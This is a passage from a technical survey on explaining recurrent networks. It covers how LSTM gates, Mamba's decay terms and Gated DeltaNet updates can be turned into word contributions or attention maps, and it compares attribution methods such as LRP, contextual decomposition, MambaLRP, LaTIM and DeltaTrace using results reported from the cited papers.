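The simplified networks of Lee, Levy and their colleagues rule out the second route but not the third. Their contributions add up correctly, but they don't predict what would happen if someone deleted a word, since the gates at all the later words might change. (RETAIN's contributions have the same limitation.)

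Stacking layers adds another complication. Lee and colleagues' Penn Treebank networks have two layers, and the second reads the hidden states of the first. Like the attention weights of an LSTM classifier, its weights therefore apply to states that already mix several words.

### Training LSTMs without the extra routes

Levy and colleagues tested how much an LSTM needs these routes by removing them and training the reduced networks from scratch. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank for two sizes of network, accuracy in per cent at finding labelled grammatical relations, and BLEU for English–German translation:

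| Network | Perplexity, medium | Perplexity, large | Grammatical relations | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Content from the current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| The same, without an output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Content and gates from the current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

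Making the content independent of earlier words did little or no harm and improved perplexity by about 3 points. This result is stronger because Levy and colleagues used settings tuned for the ordinary LSTM. It also holds on a much larger benchmark of about a billion words, where Lee and colleagues' simplest network had a perplexity of 47.2, against 47.5 for an LSTM. Removing the gates did much more harm. Levy and colleagues conclude that an LSTM's performance comes mostly from the weighted sum.

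The results show that a network can predict text well without the second route, but a trained, unmodified LSTM may still use it, since it keeps the connections from the previous hidden state to the content. A map drawn from the simplified network therefore describes only that network, just as a Diversity LSTM's heatmap describes only the Diversity LSTM. To test whether the unmodified LSTM relies on the route, one could replace the previous hidden state with its average after training, in the content equation alone, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Levy and colleagues did not do this. They also replaced only the encoder in the translation system, so those scores provide no evidence about the decoder.

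The fourth row removes the third route too, at least within a layer, because each gate now depends only on the current word. This raised perplexity by 4.1 points in the large network and lowered the translation score by 1.2 BLEU points, so letting earlier words control the gates seems to be useful for some tasks. Even in this version, deleting a word would both remove its own contribution and restore whatever its forget gate had erased.

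### From weights to contributions

*Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* had derived the same sum in 2017 and used it to score each word's contribution rather than to assign weights. Its method, cell decomposition, passes the running sum through the final tanh, output gate and readout, and scores each word by how much the result changes when its term is added. If the output gate and the readout weight are both 1, the three words in the example score 0.043, 0.089 and −0.535, which add up to the final hidden state of −0.403.

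To test the scores, the researchers extracted high-scoring phrases and built a simple classifier that looks only for those phrases. It answered 74.3% of questions about films correctly, compared with 80.1% for the LSTM itself. Its accuracy was 69.4% when the scores ignored the later forget gates, and 57.4% when the scores came from gradients. The forget gates evidently carry useful information about which words still count at the end. But the method still credits each word with everything written at its step, including any effect of earlier words.

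Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced, tries to separate these effects. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves other words:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Splitting a gate is difficult because the sigmoid and tanh functions are not additive. For two inputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, the method averages over the two orders in which they could arrive:

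$$L(y_1) = \frac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both inputs are 1, tanh(2) is 0.964 and each input gets half, 0.482, although either one alone would have given 0.762. The gates and contents are each sums of parts, so multiplying them gives a sum of products. A product goes into $\beta$ if it comes only from the phrase (and the bias terms), and into $\gamma$ otherwise. If the phrase is "good" and an earlier "not" closes the input gate, that effect goes into $\gamma$. Multiplying the final $\beta$ by the readout weights gives the phrase's score.

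The separation is incomplete. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole because splitting it didn't improve their results, so words outside the phrase can still scale its score up or down. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) also says that the method is only an approximation and that dividing the credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words adds further error.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on sentiment classifiers. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also collected long phrases whose sentiment, according to human labels, was the opposite of the whole review's. They then rated, from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. The ratings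 were 0.74 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for gradients, 0.58 for removing the phrase, 0.33 for integrated gradients and 0 for cell decomposition.

These tests assume that the LSTM treats a phrase as a reader would in isolation. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object that the labels ignore the rest of the sentence, which the LSTM can use. If the LSTM has learned that "favorite" counts against a restaurant after "used to be", then a negative score for "favorite" would be faithful to the model.

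### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's score backwards through the network, and at each sum it gives every term a share in proportion to its size. In the three-word example, the cell's −0.427 splits into −0.56 for the new content and 0.133 for the old memory, and the 0.133 then splits into 0.09 for the second word and 0.043 for the first. These shares match the contributions in the table. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, show that the two match in general if the content depends only on the current word. In an ordinary LSTM, LRP also divides the −0.56 between the third word and the previous hidden state, then passes the hidden state's share back to earlier words, so it covers the second route.

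In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) assigned all of the score to the signal and none to the gate wherever a gate multiplies a signal, reasoning that the gate's value already determines how much of the signal passes through. A "not" that affected the prediction only by closing a gate at "good" would therefore receive no credit.

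The 2019 evaluation by Arras, Osman and colleagues included a task in which each number's contribution to the output was known. They trained 50 one-unit LSTMs to subtract the second of two marked numbers in a sequence from the first and ignore the rest. A correct explanation should give the first marked number a score that rises with its value, the second a score that falls with its value, and everything else a score of zero.

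| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Replacing inputs with zeros | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |

All four methods were nearly perfect on addition, which doesn't require the LSTM to store which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that gates near 0 or 1 make contextual decomposition's splitting of the sigmoid inaccurate. They think replacing inputs with zeros fails because the LSTM was never trained on a sequence with only one marked number. That cannot explain why three-quarters of the scores fell on unmarked positions, since blanking an unmarked position leaves both marked numbers in place. A likelier reason is that every step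 in training contained a number of at least 0.5, so any blank step differs from the training data.

Contextual decomposition can still be useful for text, despite its failure on subtraction. Arras and colleagues also removed up to three words per sentence from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. They scored each method on a scale where 0 was the accuracy lost by removing random words and 100 was the accuracy lost by removing the words whose absence mattered most. LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. LRP scored only −3 when it divided relevance equally between gate and signal, so its success depends heavily on the rule for gates.

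Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, compared LRP with cell decomposition. They checked how often the highest-scoring word was the right one, in per cent:

| Highest-scoring word | Network | Cell decomposition | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the subject of the coming verb | LSTM | 86 | 86 |
| Is the subject of the coming verb | GRU | 84 | 90 |
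| Is on a human list of relevant words | LSTM | 72 | 74 |
| Is on a human list of relevant words | GRU | 54 | 85 |

Always choosing the word just before the verb would find the subject about 66% of the time. Poerner and colleagues advise against cell decomposition because it doesn't account for all the routes by which information can travel. But the gap is large only for the GRU. For the LSTM, following the content back to earlier words hardly improved the choice of the top word. This suggests that the second route matters little in unmodified LSTMs on these tasks, which the ablations could not show. The evidence is limited, because a method can pick the right top word and still score the others wrongly.

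Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also propose changing the LSTM to make contributions easier to trace. In one version they fix the forget gate at 1, compute the content from the current word alone and keep it positive, so that nothing fades and no two contributions cancel. Each word's weight is then simply its input gate. But that gate still depends on the network's earlier outputs, so one word can still change another's weight. Their simplest version closes this last route by removing the gates altogether:

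$$c_t = \tilde{c}_t + c_{t-1}$$

Every word now has a weight of 1, so a map of the weights would show none of the differences between words, which are all in their contents.

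## Attention maps and forgetting in Mamba models

Mamba is a recurrent architecture that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023 as a faster alternative to the Transformer. Researchers use it for language, images and video. Like the LSTM, it has a fixed-size memory and no attention layer. Researchers have still drawn attention maps for it by multiplying out its recurrence, much as Levy and colleagues did with LSTM gates.

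### Decay, write and read terms

A Mamba layer treats each entry of its input vector as a separate "channel", and each channel has a small memory $h_t$, often of 16 numbers. For one channel with input $x_t$ and output $y_t$,

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t$$

The decay term $\bar{A}_t$ does the work of a forget gate. It holds one value between 0 and 1 for each memory entry, and a value near 1 keeps the entry. The write term $\bar{B}_t$ sets how much of the input goes into each entry, and the read term $C_t$ sets how much each entry counts in the output. The layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a positive "step size" $\Delta_t$ from the current input, and then

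$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

where $A$ holds negative numbers that stay fixed after training. With $A$ at −1, a step size of 0.01 gives a decay of 0.99 and writes very little, while a step size of 2 gives a decay of 0.14 and writes a lot. One number therefore controls both keeping and writing, as the update gate does in a GRU. But $A$ differs between entries, so the same step can clear one entry and spare another. With $A$ at −0.01, a step size of 2 still keeps 98%.

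Unlike in an LSTM, none of the three terms depends on the old memory. Within a single Mamba layer, an earlier token can change later terms only through a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it.

### The implicit attention map

Substituting the recurrence into itself turns the output at step $i$ into a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i \cdot \big(\bar{A}_i \odot \cdots \odot \bar{A}_{j+1} \odot \bar{B}_j\big)$$

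Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, treat $\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}$ as the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. It is the read term at $i$, times all the decays in between, times the write term at $j$. The table works this out for one memory entry when the read term at the third token is 2:

| Token | Decay | Write | Weight at token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.4 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
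| 2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

The weights in a Mamba attention map can be negative, unlike an LSTM's unrolled weights. They can also rise again. If the fourth token has a decay of 0.9 and a read term of 10, the first token's weight rises from 0.36 to 1.62. A low weight in one row of the map therefore doesn't mean that the network has forgotten the token. Its content may still be in the memory, and the network may read it at a later token.

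A channel's weight is the sum over its memory entries, so weights of 0.5 and −0.5 in two entries appear as 0. Each channel also has its own map, and a small image model has 384 channels in each layer, compared with three attention heads in a similar Transformer, so researchers have to average the maps before plotting them. For their printed examples, Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each map to fill the colour range. They warn that some columns that look active have little activity.

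### What the map leaves out

The weighted sum is exact for the recurrence, but a Mamba network contains several other parts:

- The convolution comes before the recurrence, so $x_j$ already mixes token $j$ with up to three earlier tokens.
- After the recurrence, an output gate multiplies each channel by a value computed from the current token. A projection then mixes the channels, and the network adds the original input back and normalises the result.
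- Later layers read outputs that already combine many tokens.
- The decay, write and read terms themselves depend on the tokens. If token 3 clears the memory, the map shows a low weight on token 1 but doesn't show that token 3 was the cause.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that the convolution can matter a great deal. In their task, the network reads pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", then "B", and has to output 3. In the simplified circuit they derive, the convolution joins each token to the one before it. The position of "3" therefore holds both "B" and "3", and the layer stores them so that a later "B" will retrieve the "3". They report that trained models learn an equivalent mechanism.

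In this circuit, the map for the last "B" puts all its weight on "3" and none on the first "B", whose position holds "6" and "B". But the network retrieves "3" only because the first "B" came before it, so recall would fail if we replaced that "B" with "D".

### Tests of the plain map

Ali and colleagues tested the maps mainly on Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches. They blacked out 10% to 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and recorded the average accuracy, in per cent:

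| Ranking of the pixels | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Maps averaged over layers | 17.3 | 34.0 |
| Maps multiplied through the layers ("rollout") | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| Maps combined with gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 |

An uninformative ranking should give about the same accuracy in both columns, so the gaps of 17 to 23 points show that the maps contain information about what the classifier needs. The gaps for a Transformer of similar size were 20, 23 and 33 points. Ali and colleagues say such comparisons don't show which model is more explainable, and they suspect Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches.

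They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects in the images. The averaged map classified 67.6% of pixels correctly as object or background, against 59.7% for the Transformer's. This is evidence that the map is plausible, but not that it shows what the model used, since a classifier may also use the background.

Patches close to the class token, the position whose output the classifier uses to make its prediction, had the most influence on average across the test set. A pattern that remains after averaging over thousands of different images must come largely from position. Decay would produce this pattern because the influence of nearby patches has fewer steps to fade. The model may rely more on those patches, but we can learn little about a particular image from a bright area next to the class token.

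In a later version of the paper, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) added tests on language models. One test starts with a blank text and adds the words back in order of relevance. On school science questions, the map combined with gradients scored 0.915 with its negative values set to zero and 0.756 with them kept. The higher-scoring map therefore cannot show which words count against the answer.

Shirali and Narasimhan (2025), in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, replaced the Transformers in a protein-docking model with Vision Mamba. To explain the model's decisions, they average its implicit attention maps over all heads and layers and interpret the result as showing which pixels the model attends to. Averaging can hide that weights have opposite signs, and the maps of later layers apply to positions that already mix information from several patches.

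### Methods that cover more of the network

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024), from the same research group, adds the convolution and the output gate to the map. In *MambaLRP* (2024), Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues instead adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each input a share of the output score, and these shares should add up to that score. They started from the gradient times the input and looked for places where the total changes as it is passed backward through the model.

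MambaLRP corrects three parts of Mamba where the gradient times the input differs from the output. The first is the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$. For an input of 1, the output is 0.73 but the gradient times the input is 0.93. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant restores 0.73. The second is the output gate. Both the gate and the signal it multiplies depend on the token, so the gradient times the input counts their product twice, and MambaLRP halves the result. The third is the recurrence, where MambaLRP treats the decay, write and read terms as constants.

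Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ranked the inputs by each method and removed them from either end of the ranking. The table gives the difference between the two areas under the curve of the predicted label's score, so higher is better and a random ranking scores about 0:

| Method | Film reviews, 130 million parameters | Film reviews, 2.8 billion | Medical biographies, 2.8 billion | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
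| Gradient times input | 0.08 | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Implicit map, rollout | 0.66 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Implicit map with gradients | 1.19 | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP beat both versions of the implicit map in every column. Its rule for the recurrence mattered most. Removing that rule lowered the score from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images.

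A drawback of that rule is that it gives no credit to a token whose only effect is to clear the memory, because MambaLRP treats the decay as given. Relevance propagation in LSTMs similarly gives no credit to the gates. The ablation doesn't show that such effects are unimportant. Gradients may be a poor guide to what happens to the decay when a whole word is removed, because they describe only small changes.

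The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. When Ali and colleagues compared heatmaps with object outlines, their map with gradients classified 74.7% of pixels correctly and MambaLRP 71.2%. An example from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggests how a more faithful map could score lower on this test. MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese that had influenced the classifier's prediction, but highlighting it lowers the outline score because the watermark lies outside the object.

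Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, stay closer to the original map. They follow each token through the convolution, the recurrence, the output gate and the projection to get a vector for token $j$'s contribution to the output at token $i$. Each entry in their map is the length of this vector.

SiLU is the obstacle here too, because it acts on a sum of several tokens and is not additive. For two inputs of 1, applying SiLU to their sum gives 1.76, while applying it to each and adding the results gives 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error by default. They also trained a version of Mamba without that SiLU, which makes the decomposition exact, and report that it performed equally well.

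The tests of the maps used networks trained to copy a sequence, where each output token has one known source. The AUC here compares the scores of correct and incorrect token pairs, and average precision is higher when a map ranks the correct pairs at the top.

| Map | Mamba-1, AUC | Mamba-1, average precision | Mamba-2, AUC | Mamba-2, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit map | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
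| Implicit map with gradients | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

LaTIM's advantage is much larger on Mamba-2, a later version with a single decay value per head. The plain map may score lower because the convolution stores part of a token's content at the next positions, which would put the weight slightly off the diagonal. MambaLRP, the best method in the removal tests, did worse than chance here. The removal tests measure how well a method ranks the inputs to a classifier, while this test measures whether it finds a single source for every output token, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

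*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same expansion to video classifiers, but only at the one position from which the classifier reads. The contributions of all positions add up exactly to the memory there. READ then converts each contribution into an effect on the score of one class.

This conversion has to account for the final normalisation, which keeps only the vector's direction. A token that only makes the vector longer doesn't affect the score, so it should get no credit. Ignoring this would distort the result considerably, because 32–44% of the classifier's apparent readout direction has no influence on the score. READ also traces credit back through the convolution to the patches it came from. It only approximates the effect of later layers, because it assumes that they pass on each earlier layer's output unchanged.

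READ also addresses the position effect that Ali and colleagues saw. For each video frame, it calculates how much could reach the classifier regardless of the frame's content, then divides the frame's score by the square root of that amount. Trędowicz and colleagues report that READ is competitive with methods that need much more computation, including MambaLRP, at identifying what the classifier relies on and at locating the action. They did not compare READ with the plain implicit map.

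### Cutting the flow between chosen tokens

Researchers can also use the map to guide interventions. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set $\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}$ to zero for chosen pairs of tokens in nine consecutive layers and measured how the probability of the correct next word changed. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model they compared had completed correctly.

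Cutting the flow of information from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. This happened in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the Transformer GPT-2, and in Mamba models of several sizes. GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation ("is owned by") in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later ones.

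This is better evidence than a bright cell in a map because it shows that the prediction depends on the connection. But it covers only the direct path through the recurrence. Information about the subject can still reach the last token through intermediate tokens or the convolution, and the subject still affects the decay and write terms, so a small drop would not prove that the subject was unimportant.

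In Mamba-1 and a related model, Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result has no explanation yet. It means that a strong connection can work against the correct answer, at least in the artificial state that the cut produces. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, so their plots would have shown such a connection in the same colour as a helpful one.

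Endy and colleagues also used the fixed numbers $A$ to pick out the third of channels with the slowest decay and the third with the fastest, then cut the flow of information from the subject in one group at a time. Cutting it in the slow channels had much the same effect as cutting it in all channels, while cutting it in the fast channels had little or no effect. Slow decay is therefore associated with carrying information about the subject to the end of the prompt. This follows partly from the decay rates themselves, since a fast channel has little of that information left to lose. The result also doesn't show that the network retains the subject selectively, because $A$ is the same for every token.

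### Heads that keep almost everything

People often describe Mamba as retaining what is relevant and forgetting the rest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, found that Mamba-2 models may hardly forget at all. In Mamba-2, each head has a single decay value $\alpha_t$ per step, so the share of the first token that survives to step $t$ is simply the product

$$\alpha_2\, \alpha_3 \cdots \alpha_t$$

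In three of the eight heads examined in one layer, this product was still above 0.997 after 8,000 tokens, the length of the training texts. Their average decay per step was therefore about 0.9999996. A head with a decay of 0.999 would look the same on a plot but would have kept only 0.03% of the first token. Some heads in other layers, and others in the same layer, also had very high retention.

Such retention can do harm, because all the tokens share one memory. To retrieve what token $s$ wrote, the network reads with a $C_t$ that matches $\bar{B}_s$, and gets

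$$C_t h_t = \alpha_{s:t}\,(C_t \bar{B}_s)\, x_s \;+\; \sum_{i \ne s} \alpha_{i:t}\,(C_t \bar{B}_i)\, x_i$$

where $\alpha_{s:t}$ is the product of the decays after step $s$. The first part is the wanted content and the sum is interference from every other token. The interference would be zero if all the $\bar{B}_i$ were at right angles to each other, but a memory of fixed size has room for only so many such directions. Smaller decays would remove the interference from old tokens.

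Consistent with this, all but the smallest model could almost perfectly repeat a five-digit number hidden in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but the models did badly or failed completely beyond 16,000. They failed even when the number had occurred very recently. If they had simply forgotten too much, they should still have recalled recent numbers.

Chen and colleagues then made a trained model forget more, without retraining it. In one version, they multiplied every decay by 0.9999 and every write term by 0.75. The first factor looks negligible, but over 8,000 steps it leaves 45% of the old content, and over 32,000 steps 4%. In the other version, they subtracted from the memory everything older than the last $r$ tokens:

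$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - \alpha_{t-r+1}\cdots\alpha_t\; h_{t-r}$$

This gives exactly the memory the layer would have if it had started $r$ tokens ago with the same inputs. Both versions reduced the rise in prediction error on long texts.

The product of the decays shows only that the first token's content is still in the memory, where it could be harmless or even useful. The intervention shows that the old content was causing errors on long texts, since predictions improved without it. Subtracting the old content is the cleaner test, because the other version also weakens writing to the memory, which made predictions worse on short texts.

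High retention also does not mean that a network uses what it retains. When Endy and colleagues cut the flow of information from the first token to the last, they saw a pronounced effect in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models. This is only suggestive, because their prompts were short and some of their models differed from Chen and colleagues'.

Chen and colleagues think the models never learned to forget because eight thousand tokens did not fill their memory. When the researchers trained a model on texts of only 512 tokens, it could at first retrieve numbers from longer texts, but this ability declined as training went on, while retrieval within 512 tokens improved. The length of training text needed before a model learned to forget grew in proportion to the size of its memory. Whether a Mamba model discards old words therefore depends on how long its training texts were, not just on whether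 it has a forgetting mechanism.

### Gates that provably remove a token

Mamba's step size can also be read as a sign of which tokens the network ignores, because a token with a step size of 0 leaves the memory unchanged. Parveen and Zia (2026) tested this idea in *Certified, Not Explained*, using a model that judges whether a lung nodule is malignant. The model divides a CT image into 64 patches and passes them through one Mamba block in both directions. It uses the output to predict six features that radiologists rate, such as how spiky the nodule's edge is, and computes the malignancy score from these six alone.

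They added a gate for each patch that can reach exactly 0, which an ordinary sigmoid gate never does. They call a gate at 0 closed. They list five paths by which a patch can affect the block's output: the convolution, the step size, a direct connection that skips the memory, the output gate and the connection that adds the original input back.

Setting the step size to 0 stops a patch from writing to the memory at its own position, but the patch still has influence because the convolution has already passed its content to the next three positions, which write it instead. If the gate blocks the patch before the convolution, none of its content enters the recurrence, so the step size doesn't need to be 0.

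Parveen and Zia prove that a closed patch has no effect at all on the predictions if two conditions hold:

- The gate sets the patch's input to the convolution to zero.
- The final average over positions gives the patch's position a weight of zero.

A network with several blocks also needs to gate the output gate and the added input, or a later block could pick up the patch again. The proof assumes that the pattern of open and closed gates stays the same.

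They checked the result on 15 trained models by opening and closing the paths in ten combinations and changing the closed patches. When the conditions held, the largest change in any output score was exactly 0. Otherwise, it was between 4.1 and 6.7, and a change of 4.1 is enough to move a probability from 50% to 98%. The gates closed about two-thirds of the patches with almost no change in accuracy. The model's AUC was 0.8425, compared with 0.8428 for a similar model without gates.

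This is the strongest evidence in this field that a gate discards something, but the gate pattern does not explain the decision, partly because the gates depend on the image. In an earlier model, Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with air and let the network recompute its gates. Every closed patch opened again, and the scores for the six features changed by 0.445 on average. The closed patches had therefore influenced the prediction by helping to determine which patches were closed.

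The gate maps also failed a test of whether they depend on what the model has learned about the diagnosis. Parveen and Zia trained a model on shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing real about malignancy. Its gate maps were as similar to those of a model trained on the true labels as the maps of two such models with different random starts were to each other. A likely reason is that training also used outlines of the nodules for half the patients, from which the gates learned where the nodule is. A doctor could see from the map that the model had found the nodule, but not why it classified the nodule as malignant.

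Among the open patches, the gate values were a poor guide to importance. MambaLRP, the implicit attention map and even gradient times input ranked the patches better. When Parveen and Zia trained new models on selected patches only, the patches chosen by the gate carried more information about the diagnosis than random ones, but no more than those chosen by the implicit attention map.

### Gated DeltaNet

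Some newer recurrent layers also break the link between the decay values and what survives. Gated DeltaNet keeps a matrix $S_t$ that stores values $v_t$ under keys $k_t$, both of which are vectors. With keys of length 1, its update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,\big(S_{t-1} - \beta_t\, S_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

The retention gate $\alpha_t$ multiplies the old memory, and the write gate $\beta_t$ controls how far the layer replaces what it has stored under the current key. If both gates are 1, the new value completely replaces the old one under that key and leaves everything stored under orthogonal keys unchanged. The layer can therefore erase a particular fact while the retention gate stays at 1. The product of the retention gates no longer gives the share of an earlier token that survives, because that share also depends on how similar the later keys are to that token's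 key.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, follow the effect of each token through these updates. They run the model twice on the same prompt and a fixed response, the second time with chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. DeltaTrace then works backwards through the network to divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens, so that their shares add up to it exactly. Tokens with positive shares supported the response, and those with negative shares opposed it.

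DeltaTrace also gives credit to changes in the retention and write gates, whereas MambaLRP treats the terms that control Mamba's memory as constants. Suppose a gate is at 0.5 in the masked run and 1 in the normal run, while the content it multiplies goes from 2 to 4. The product rises from 1 to 4. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other factor, so the gate gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the content gets 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, which add up to the rise of 3. A token that matters only because it opens a gate can therefore receive some of the credit. Using the average is a convention, and another rule could divide the same total differently.

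Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that combines attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. They used two measures based on deleting tokens to compare its rankings with those of FlashTrace, a method that follows importance through long responses. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by the other. Because the model has ordinary attention layers too, these scores don't show how accurately DeltaTrace handles the recurrent memory on its own. The shares DeltaTrace gives to tokens add up to the effect of masking all the chosen tokens together, so a single token's share doesn't predict the effect of masking only that token.
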